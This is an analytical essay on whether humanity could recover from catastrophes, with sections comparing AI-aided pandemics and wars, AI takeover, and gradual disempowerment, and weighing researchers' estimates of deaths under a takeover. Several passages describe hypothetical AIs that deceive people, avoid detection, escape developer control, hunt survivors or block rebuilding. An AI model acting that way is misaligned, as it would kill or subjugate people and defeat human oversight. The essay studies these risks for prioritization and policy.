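A population growing at a constant rate r takes ln(N/N₀)/r years to grow from N₀ to N. The table shows how long survivors would take to reach 8 billion.

| Survivors | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 230 years | 2,300 years |
| 80 million | 460 years | 4,600 years |
| 800,000 | 920 years | 9,200 years |
| 8,000 | 1,400 years | 13,800 years |

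The time a population takes to recover usually depends more on its growth rate than on the number of survivors. Eighty million people growing at 0.1% a year would take more than three times as long to reach 8 billion as 8,000 people growing at 1% a year.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez treated population growth of about 1% a year as normal for farming societies, which is much too high as a long-term average. Hanson estimated that the world's farming population doubled every thousand years, or grew about 0.07% a year, and he expected survivors to return to present levels within 20,000 years. At that rate, 100 people would need about 26,000 years, so 20,000 years is enough only if counted from when the population reaches several thousand. But people on empty land can grow in number much faster, as the first New Zealanders did for more than four centuries. Survivors might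 therefore grow at 1% a year or more until good farmland became scarce, and more slowly after that.

Civilization could also recover long before the population did, since the world had fewer than a billion people when Britain industrialized.

The essay *Population After a Catastrophe* (2023) argues that the population would probably never return to its present size. People's ideas about family size change slowly, so a woman who planned to have one or two children before the catastrophe would be unlikely to want five afterwards. If survivors rebuilt quickly, contraception, education and pensions would soon bring birth rates down again. If they rebuilt slowly, high birth rates would come with high death rates. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, a population of 1 billion would take about 2,000 years to reach 8 billion.

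The essay concludes that a fast recovery could produce a smaller population that soon begins to shrink. Fewer people would then have less time to find a way to stop the decline before they could no longer maintain modern industry. This decline would happen after industry had returned, a period that most estimates of recovery don't cover.

The argument is strongest for survivors in rich countries who keep their hospitals and schools. After a severe collapse, subsistence farmers would have a better chance of surviving, and many of them already have large families. Most people would also lose reliable contraception, so they would have less control over how many children they had. Groups that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population, though the essay points out that their children might not do the same. Low birth rates are therefore a plausible limit on how far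 the population regrows, but a much less plausible cause of extinction among a few thousand farmers.

### A model of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures in which civilization may collapse and recover several times. They wanted to know how long a civilization would be active over 1,000 years, partly to judge how easily astronomers could detect others like it. Their model follows technology and a stock of resources from year to year:

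1. While civilization is active, technology grows by a fixed amount each year and resources shrink by a fixed amount.
2. Civilization collapses when resources run out, or when a random disaster strikes.
3. A set share of its technology survives, and civilization stays inactive for a set number of years.
4. Resources then return to a set fraction of their original level, and growth begins again.

Civilization was active 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. In seven of the ten scenarios, it collapsed in all 200 runs. The results usually depended most on what fraction of resources returned and how fast people used them up.

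Simple arithmetic reproduces the lowest figure. The scenario behind it begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so civilization collapses after 240 years. It is then inactive for 100 years and recovers 10% of its original resources, or 60 units, which last 24 years. If this cycle repeats for the rest of the 1,000 years, civilization is active for 384 years, or 38% of the time. If it recovered 80% each time, it would be active for 70% of the time.

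Those inputs are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues say their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They describe the society in this scenario as having a low impact on its environment, yet they gave it the fastest resource use of the ten scenarios. In the two scenarios that never collapse, society uses no resources and faces no random disasters, so the inputs rule out collapse.

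The model also can't estimate the chance of permanent stagnation, because resources always return after a set delay. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on how long civilization is active, since technology doesn't affect how fast people use resources or how soon those resources recover. A civilization that kept 20% of its technology would restart on the same date as one that kept 90%.

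## Which AI catastrophes people could recover from

The recovery estimates so far assume that survivors live in many separate places, that nobody is hunting them, and that the shock eventually ends, as when soot settles or an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Some AI catastrophes would fit these assumptions and others would not, so a single figure for the chance of recovering from "an AI catastrophe" would mean very little.

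Forecasts often group these outcomes together. AI researchers use the term p(doom) for their guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some researchers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Two people who both say 20% may therefore have very different outcomes in mind. The table sorts four broad scenarios by what they would leave behind.

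| Scenario | What is left | Does the danger end? | Does the earlier evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause a pandemic or attack infrastructure | Survivors, with most equipment intact after a pandemic | Probably | Mostly |
| AI helps to start a war | Survivors, mainly in countries far from the fighting | Probably, though the cold may last a decade | Mostly |
| People lose control to an AI that keeps acting | Anything from nobody to most of humanity | Not while the AI lasts | Very little |
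| People gradually and permanently lose influence | Nearly everyone, with working industry | There may be no single shock | No |

### Three separate endpoints

In their October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment. These outcomes can overlap, but evidence that AI could cause one is not evidence that it could cause the others.

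The Sienickis define recoverability as Q, the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once an AI catastrophe has happened. In simpler notation than theirs, the total existential risk is

p(1 − Q) + g,

where p is the chance of such a catastrophe and g is the chance of reaching one of the three outcomes without one. They give no estimates. If p were 10%, Q were 95% and g were 2%, the total would be 2.5%, and even perfect recovery plans would remove only half a percentage point.

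Q also can't be found by multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the three outcomes, because the outcomes may share causes. If each had a 90% chance of being avoided, multiplying would give 73%. The true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if no two ever happened together, to 90%, if all three always did.

An average value of Q can also mislead, because it can fall even when existential risk falls. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a pandemic from which humanity has a 95% chance of recovering, and a 2% chance of an AI takeover from which it cannot recover. Q is then 76%, and the existential risk is 2.4%. If governments halve the chance of the pandemic, the risk falls to 2.2%, but Q also falls, to 63%, because takeovers now make up more of the remaining chance of catastrophe.

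The Sienickis add that several centuries without recovery would not prove a loss permanent. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible has to explain why recovery is no longer realistic. Exhausted resources or repeated disasters might prevent recovery after a pandemic, and the AI itself might prevent it after an AI takeover.

### Attacks and wars that end

People who used AI to cause a pandemic would depend on the same food and power systems as everyone else, so a collapse would probably disrupt their work too. Once the disease stopped spreading, survivors would face much the same task as after a natural pandemic. Rodriguez's estimates are therefore useful here, but attackers could try to reach places that a natural disease would miss. This would make a single cause more likely to kill every group of survivors.

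An attack on infrastructure would leave more people alive at first but could do more damage to equipment, as a solar storm would. Heavy dependence on AI could make either disaster worse. The Sienickis note that an organization may have the legal authority and physical access to shut down a dangerous system but no other way to do the system's work. Backups can fail together if they rely on the same communications or suppliers. A city whose hospitals, power company and food distributors all used one AI service might lose all three at once, even if their staff and buildings were unharmed. But a copy of an AI model on a salvaged computer could help survivors repair pumps or identify medicines for as long as the computer worked.

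AI might help start a nuclear war by giving a false warning or misleading leaders. But the cause of the war would make little difference to the harvests that followed, so the earlier famine estimates would still apply. The war would no longer be comparable to other nuclear wars if automated weapons kept fighting after the governments that launched them had fallen. But most such weapons would probably stop within years without factories to supply fuel and parts.

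### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, whose economists had studied recovery from nuclear attack during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

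The RAND team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and widely dispersed. They could not rule out extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team considered extreme heating a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about, according to their report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

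Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer wrote that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He also thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. That number is close to the long-term genetic thresholds, but by Rodriguez's estimate it would probably be too few if the survivors were scattered across the world. The RAND team also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

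The study is good evidence that killing everyone by these three means would be difficult. It gives no probability of extinction and can't exclude methods the team didn't consider. It also doesn't rule out the other two endpoints. An AI might not have to kill most people to control them. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day, although the country had about nine million people. An AI that gained control this way could decide later what to do with the population.

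### An AI that outlasts the collapse

The last of the four requirements matters most for recovery. The Sociable reports that RAND's team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down if enough people died. An AI that needed people to run its power stations and replace its chips might therefore not last long after a collapse. Advanced chips would be a problem for it because survivors would take longest to make them again. If the AI failed, survivors would face a shock that had ended, and the evidence discussed earlier would apply.

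An AI that could run its own mines and factories and do its own repairs might keep acting for centuries. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged the systems of its time incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios, so this scenario concerns more capable ones.

Living in many separate groups would give people much less protection from such an AI. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of finding and destroying each of the 800 groups in Rodriguez's calculation. About five groups would remain after 500 years, and the chance that any remained after 1,000 years would be only about 3%. Survivors could replace these losses by founding new groups at a rate of 1% a year, but only if the AI got no better at finding them.

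Recovery would also make people easier to find. A few families living in a forest might go unnoticed for generations, but a town with furnaces, radios and a power station would be harder to hide. Each step towards industry could therefore put survivors in greater danger, whereas in the earlier scenarios they become safer as they trade and rebuild.

### Whether an AI in control would kill everyone

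Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In a review of the book, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares set out the basic case that an AI completely indifferent to people could use the energy and materials that keep them alive for its own purposes. It might consume living things for fuel, or take so much of the Sun's energy that Earth froze. Even if it did not need these resources, it would have a reason to remove people, because a species that had built one superintelligence might build another. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever.

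Soares also does not expect people to survive by being useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and most of those left are kept because some people like horses. An AI might keep people for a similar reason, but only if it cared about them. Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right values.

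Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put this at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". His main argument is that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month, and killing people might gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in.

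Christiano still saw several ways billions might die. He thought the most likely was a conflict between powerful AIs, in which the side that stopped to protect people might lose. A weaker AI might also kill people during a takeover because it had no other safe way to deal with them. Some AIs might dislike people or want to use Earth for something else.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that if misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. For the period of industrial expansion, he gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were in a hurry or competing with one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the AIs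 would spare people during the expansion, which he rounds to 70%.

After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5 for killing during the takeover. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He also counts as dead some people who would still be biologically alive, such as those whose minds an AI had changed beyond recognition without their consent.

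Nearly all of the disagreement is about the first number, the 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. A reader who found Greenblatt's argument reasonable put that chance at no more than 10–15%. With 15%, the same multiplication gives 12% instead of 68%. Both sides agree that a powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them, so the dispute is mainly about what a powerful AI would want.

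Yudkowsky and Soares answer the more hopeful view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. They accept that people can come to care a little about almost any idea they encounter, but doubt that an AI would pick up preferences the same way just because its training text mentioned them. They also think an AI is unlikely to care about people in the right way, because it might like something that resembles people and prefer to make its own version.

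Christiano makes a good case that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources, so an AI's need for resources is not enough to show that everyone would die. But the AI would still need a reason to spare them, and nobody has observed what goals a superhuman AI would have once it no longer needed people. There is little evidence for either near-certain extinction or Greenblatt's estimate of 25%.

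### Why survival would not be recovery

If Greenblatt's estimate of deaths is right, an AI takeover might leave about 4 billion people alive. That would meet any genetic threshold and every published estimate of the population an industrial economy needs. But Greenblatt expects those people to be disempowered and the long-term future to be much worse. He also notes that an AI with only a slight interest in human survival might destroy the living world and keep people in a shelter.

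Soares's point about a second superintelligence suggests why an AI might never let survivors rebuild. People would need industry and growing knowledge to make a rival AI, so even an AI willing to spare them would have a reason to limit their factories, computers and research. It might feed them well and cure their diseases while stopping them from ever recovering.

An AI might also give people a comfortable industrial society but keep all the important decisions for itself. This would disempower them, though not necessarily permanently, since the AI might break down, split into competing systems, or return power to people. But unlike survivors of a nuclear winter, who can expect the sky to clear whatever they do, people living under the AI would have no similar reason to expect improvement.

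In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by then. By these estimates, most people would still be alive in more than half of the cases where humanity had irreversibly damaged its future.

### Losing influence without a disaster

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose most of their income from labor, and with it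 much of their power to strike, boycott or bargain.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make others harder to prevent. A government might try to protect workers, but companies profiting from AI could use their growing wealth to influence voters and laws. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Organizations that insisted on having humans make decisions would lose to faster competitors.

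AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the important economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems can outbid them for land, energy and materials. Deaths might then come many years after the loss of control, whereas in most collapse scenarios the deaths come first.

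History is a poor guide to whether people could recover after machines replace their labor. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal governments have depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. After the Black Death, English laborers could demand higher wages because employers could not do without them. A government or employer with machines to do all its work would not face that pressure, and could last no matter how badly it treated people.

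The Sienickis stress that delegating decisions is not in itself disempowerment if people can still take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. Whether people could regain that capacity would depend partly on what they still knew how to do. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models skills that grow with practice and decay when AI does the work. In the model, recovery took 28 units of time if a quarter of the original capability for relearning remained, and about 78 if only 1% remained.

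That recovery would be slower, though the paper calls the dependence "practically irreversible" when institutions have lost nearly all their capability. It recommends maintaining training programs, written records and apprenticeships. Survivors of an ordinary collapse would need these too, but they would have to practise their skills to eat, while people whom AI supplied with everything would have much less reason to practise theirs.

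According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), incentives determine the point of no return. Early on, institutions can still pay to train people and rebuild their own expertise. Later, this would cost so much more than leaving the work to AI that no institution would find it rational. People might still be able to learn to run a hospital or a ministry, but nobody would pay them to do so. The paper does not estimate where this threshold lies.

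These accounts may underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they include feedback that worsens the loss of control but omit feedback that could slow or reverse it. People would notice what was happening, argue about it and organize. Their expectations alone could change events, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and different outcomes in different countries, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

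This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness. It is less reassuring about what would happen after people had lost their influence, since a strike has little force if the employer no longer needs workers. Resistance would be most effective while institutions still depended on people, but it might also turn a gradual loss into a violent one. If the fighting caused a collapse and the AI systems failed too, the ordinary evidence on recovery would apply to the survivors.

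## How the chance of recovery should affect priorities among AI risks

An AI-aided pandemic may be much more likely than an AI takeover, but people would be much more likely to recover from it. Deciding which danger to work on first therefore requires considering both how likely each one is and how much of the future it would destroy.

### Calculating the long-term loss

As a share of everything the future could be worth, the expected long-term loss from a catastrophe is

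P × [e + (1 − e)s + (1 − e)(1 − s)v].

P is the chance that the catastrophe happens. If it does, e is the chance that it causes extinction, and s is the chance that any survivors never recover. Finally, v is the share of the future's value lost even if they do recover, for example because the rebuilt society is a lasting tyranny. The formula treats extinction and unrecovered collapse as total losses and leaves out the deaths in the catastrophe itself.

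The numbers in this table are invented. The takeover destroys 90% of the future's value, however many people survive it.

| Invented case | P | e | s | v | Expected long-term loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided disaster, low v | 5% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.53% |
| AI-aided disaster, higher v | 5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1.24% |
| AI takeover | 1% | – | – | – | 0.9% |

The takeover is the greater loss if v is below about 13%, even though it is only a fifth as likely as the AI-aided disaster. If v is higher, the disaster is the greater loss.

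The part in square brackets equals 1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)(1 − v), so s and v have the same effect on the result. Researchers have tried to estimate s. MacAskill put the chance of recovery at about 95% with today's resources and about 90% without easily reached fossil fuels, which makes s 5% to 10%. Raising s from 5% to 10% in the first row would increase the loss only to 0.77%, still less than the loss from the takeover. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate v, the least studied number in the formula, though which AI risk comes first can depend on it.

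### Whether a rebuilt society would have worse values

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead argued that a catastrophe could do lasting damage even if people rebuilt. He noted that over the last few centuries, science and technology advanced faster than ever before, democracy spread, and many countries abolished slavery. Nobody knows exactly why this progress happened, and no disaster since it began has killed more than about 5% of the world's people. Beckstead compared our position to that of someone looking after a sapling without knowing how trees grow. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, that person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

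Economic historians disagree about how much industrialization depended on luck. Joel Mokyr told Beckstead that it needed an unusual scientific culture, in which people tested accepted ideas and looked for practical uses for what they found. If Mokyr is right, survivors could lose that culture even if they kept every textbook.

Moral progress may be even less secure. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable and depended heavily on particular campaigners. A rebuilt society might therefore have railways and antibiotics but still practice slavery. Beckstead also worried that a disaster could hit open societies hardest and leave authoritarian governments in a stronger position. One of them might use later technology to make its power permanent.

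He considered three reasons why a catastrophe might instead improve the future. It might serve as a warning, interrupt harmful trends such as environmental damage, or delay dangerous technology until people were wiser. He found none of them strong enough. The 1918 influenza made people think about pandemics, for example, but did little to prepare them for nuclear weapons. A reader, Soeren Mindermann, replied that a disaster caused by poor cooperation between countries might teach a more general lesson, and that institutions could also improve in the extra time.

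The Black Death had mixed effects of this kind. Serfdom largely disappeared in western Europe afterwards, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened their control over peasants during the following centuries.

Much of the disagreement is about whether today's values are unusually good for an industrial society. If they are, a rebuilt society would probably have worse values, and v would be positive. If today's values are typical, a rebuilt society could as easily have better ones, and v could be close to zero or even negative. Historians can't say which is true because they have only one industrial revolution to study.

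### Building AI a second time

A society that recovered fully could eventually build powerful AI again. Beckstead thought the danger of losing control of it would be much higher if less capable scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian government.

Only the change in danger counts towards v, because people today face the danger too. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. If another disaster strikes before anyone builds powerful AI, and the rebuilt society faces the same 10% risk when it builds such AI, this adds nothing to v. If its risk is 20%, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe falls from 90% to 80%, and v is about 11%. If its risk is 5%, v is about −6%. In the invented example, a later risk of about 22% would be enough to make the recoverable disaster worse than the takeover.

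The timing of the disaster also matters. If people had already built powerful AI safely and then lost it in a collapse, their descendants might have to take the whole 10% risk again, which would make v equal to 10%.

Survivors would probably have a long time to prepare for advanced AI, since advanced chips would be among the last things they could make. Beckstead doubted this would help much, because it is hard to know decades ahead what safety work a technology will need. Survivors might also find trained AI models on old computers and use them long before they could test them properly.

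A rebuilt society might also spend longer in the period when it has weapons that could destroy it but few ways to protect itself. If the chance of another collapse in that period were 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding one would be 82% over 100 years and 67% over 200. If scarce fuel and metals lengthened the period from 100 years to 200, v would be about 18%, or less if people could recover from the second collapse too.

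*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a post on the EA Forum, turns this idea into a set of models. Civilization moves between states such as preindustrial, industrial and "time of perils", the period when people can make such weapons but have no self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. Each move has a probability, and success means settling other star systems. In the simplest version, the probabilities are the same after every collapse. In another, the chance of success falls with each collapse because earlier societies have used up the easiest resources.

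If each collapse uses up resources that later societies need, a war that destroys cities is worse than a pandemic that leaves them standing. That would be a reason to give AI-caused wars higher priority than AI-aided pandemics that were equally likely and deadly.

The author later published a calculator in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, with an example based on rough guesses. In it, humanity's chance of success is 52% now, but would be 27% after a fall to early industrial technology and 23% after a fall to preindustrial life. These falls would therefore be 48% and 56% as bad as extinction. If s is 5%, the larger loss implies a v of more than 50%. Other users got very different results. The models also leave out changes in values after a collapse and represent AI only crudely, so they omit much of what makes v uncertain.

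In the comments on *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, the same author made a rough comparison with AI, assuming a 1% to 2% yearly chance of a major catastrophe short of extinction. Over 10 to 20 years, this adds up to between 10% and 33%, though he gave 20% to 35%. If such a catastrophe reduced the chance of long-term success by a tenth, the expected loss would be 1% to 3%, well below Ord's estimate for AI. If it halved that chance, the loss would be 5% to 17%, which could be above or below Ord's figure. A critic there thought these catastrophes were unlikely to outrank AI and asked for an explicit model of the assumptions under which they would.

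### Spending on food or on AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending on planning and research for resilient foods with spending on AI safety research as ways to protect the long-term future. It uses two versions of a model, one based partly on a survey of researchers and the other on Anders Sandberg's estimates.

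| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the US | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term value lost after such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Time for which preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

The second row combines the effects of extinction, failure to recover and lasting damage after recovery. For AI, their inputs imply about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. They expected about 500 people to be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrived. Doubling that number would cost around $3 billion and prevent 3% of the bad outcomes.

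Even after $100 million of spending, another dollar on resilient foods did about six times as much good as one on AI safety in the survey version of the model, and three or four times as much in Sandberg's. The modeled probability that food was the better use of that dollar was 84% and 93%. The first dollars spent on food did about 400 and 100 times as much good as those spent on AI safety, mainly because almost nobody had worked on the problem.

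The two versions agree partly because their different assumptions offset each other, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Sandberg expected far less lasting damage from a war, but assumed that preparation would cost half as much and stay useful nearly four times as long. About half of the benefit in the survey version came from smaller disasters that cut the world's food supply by around 10%. Respondents thought these would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg's figure was 0.03%. If the survey version used his estimates of lasting damage for both kinds of disaster, preparation would go from six times as effective as AI safety to roughly half as effective.

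Only eight of the 32 researchers replied to the survey. Four of them had ties to ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the answers, and that uncertainty about the far future weakens their conclusions.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It used figures of about $10 million a year for AI safety spending and less than $1 million for all spending on resilient foods up to that point. Its example of increasingly general AI was GPT-3, which has long been out of date. If the AI safety field has grown well beyond 500 people, one more researcher would probably add less than the model assumed.

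Faster progress in AI also shortens the time for which food preparations would be useful. Denkenberger and colleagues expected powerful AI to end their usefulness, by either destroying humanity or providing better ways to survive a famine. If it arrived within ten years, the 75 useful years in Sandberg's version would shrink to ten, and AI safety would be about twice as effective in his version too.

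The next dollar can do more good on a neglected problem than on a larger one. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparations for a long failure of industry would do more good than spending it on AI safety. They still considered AI safety more important overall and thought it should receive more money in total.

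### Prevention, response and resilience

The best way to spend money on a risk also depends on where people could stop it. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described three layers of defense. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The chance of extinction is

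p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that it then causes extinction. In the longer formula above, P is c × g.

Halving any of the three numbers halves p, so planners should ask which is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, response can do little because the impact would affect the whole world at once, so deflecting the asteroid or securing food supplies would help more. For most risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending a substantial amount on all three layers if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out.

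One example of an AI catastrophe is a system that suddenly becomes much more capable and kills everyone to stop people interfering with its goals. Such rapid improvement would leave few chances to respond. Survival plans would also offer little protection, because a deliberate attacker can anticipate them. Most of the effort against a takeover should therefore go into prevention. An AI-aided pandemic would give people more chances to contain the disease, protect isolated groups and help survivors rebuild.

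In the first row of the invented example, halving the chance of the disaster would reduce the expected loss by 0.27 percentage points. Halving e, s and v together would reduce it by almost as much, 0.26 points. Halving e alone would reduce it by only 0.02 points, so a shelter that prevented extinction but did nothing to help people rebuild would be much less useful. Halving the chance of the takeover would reduce the loss by 0.45 points, which would make it the best choice if all these measures cost the same, but not if it cost twice as much as halving the chance of the disaster.

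A disaster can also weaken the defenses against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the collision of two airliners on a runway, the deadliest accident in aviation history. The airport was crowded because a terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted traffic to it, so the planes could not use the usual separate routes. Similarly, a pandemic or war could leave governments too weak, or too suspicious of one another, to agree on limits for dangerous AI. Preventing the first disaster would then also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

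### Objections to ranking risks by long-term loss

The formula gives no weight to the deaths themselves, though billions of deaths would be terrible whatever happened afterwards. In the invented example, if v were below about −6%, the formula would rate the disaster as an improvement even if half of humanity died, which few people would accept. Parfit's argument that extinction is much worse than a war with survivors does not require ignoring the deaths in the war.

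Ranking the risks by expected deaths could also reverse their order. If the AI-aided disaster killed half of the world's 8 billion people, a 5% chance of it would mean 200 million expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a takeover that killed everyone would mean 80 million. The disaster would then rank first whatever the value of v.

Work on AI safety or on preparing for food shortfalls may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that saving one expected life costs $16 to $12,000 through AI safety and $0.20 to $400 through preparing for a 10% food shortfall. They cite estimates of $900 to $7,000 for global health programs. The first two ranges come from very uncertain models, while the health estimates rest on much better evidence.

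This difference in evidence supports another objection, that recovery odds are too uncertain to guide spending. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, argued that even someone who places a very high value on the far future has good reason to consider helping people now instead of reducing catastrophic risks, because the benefits are more certain.

But donors can't avoid making assumptions about recovery. As *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* points out, someone who funds only work to prevent extinction, for the sake of the long-term future, already assumes that this achieves more than preventing lesser catastrophes would. Donors also don't always need a precise value for v. In the invented example, they only need to know whether it is above or below 13%. Plausible values lie on both sides, which favors work that helps in either case, such as stronger security for AI models, which would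 make it harder for attackers to steal a model and for a model to escape its developer's control.

Concentrating on extinction could lead people to neglect disasters that would kill billions but leave survivors. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that AI might be the most urgent risk because it was more likely than other dangers to be fully existential "as opposed to a merely billions dead catastrophe". Beckstead replied that lesser disasters are usually far more likely than extinction. If one is 50 times as likely, it needs to destroy only 2% of the future's value on average to be as serious as extinction. He therefore favored working on both, though he thought AI was the most plausible exception because it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser disaster.

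In the comments, Carl Shulman, who also researches long-term risks, agreed that the totals were often similar. He suggested that the most extreme versions of a risk might still deserve extra attention because institutions rarely study them. Beckstead answered that the less extreme versions seemed about equally neglected. Shulman also argued that most of the long-term loss from an AI takeover would come from the kind of civilization the AI built, not from human extinction itself. On that view, a plan that kept some people alive under the AI's control would save very little long-term value.

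### Where laws and companies draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies define catastrophic harm mainly by casualties and financial losses. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

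New York's RAISE Act will use the same figures when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law or company policy | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
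| New York, RAISE Act (final version, 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023 version) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

None of these definitions depends on whether people could recover. Under the two state laws, an AI-aided chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people would count as catastrophic, and so would an AI-aided pandemic that killed 4 billion. An AI takeover without deaths, injuries or major damage might not count under either law, and a gradual loss of human influence would not be a single incident.

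Low, easily measured thresholds make sense for laws that require quick action. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, too soon for anyone to know the effects on later centuries. Smaller accidents can also warn of larger ones. But regulators can't use these thresholds to decide which catastrophes deserve the most money or attention.

California's Department of Technology will review some of the law's definitions every year from 2027, including those that determine which models and companies it covers, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers who wanted to take recovery into account could expand that definition to include events that would be hard to reverse, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's control, even if the system had not yet hurt anyone.
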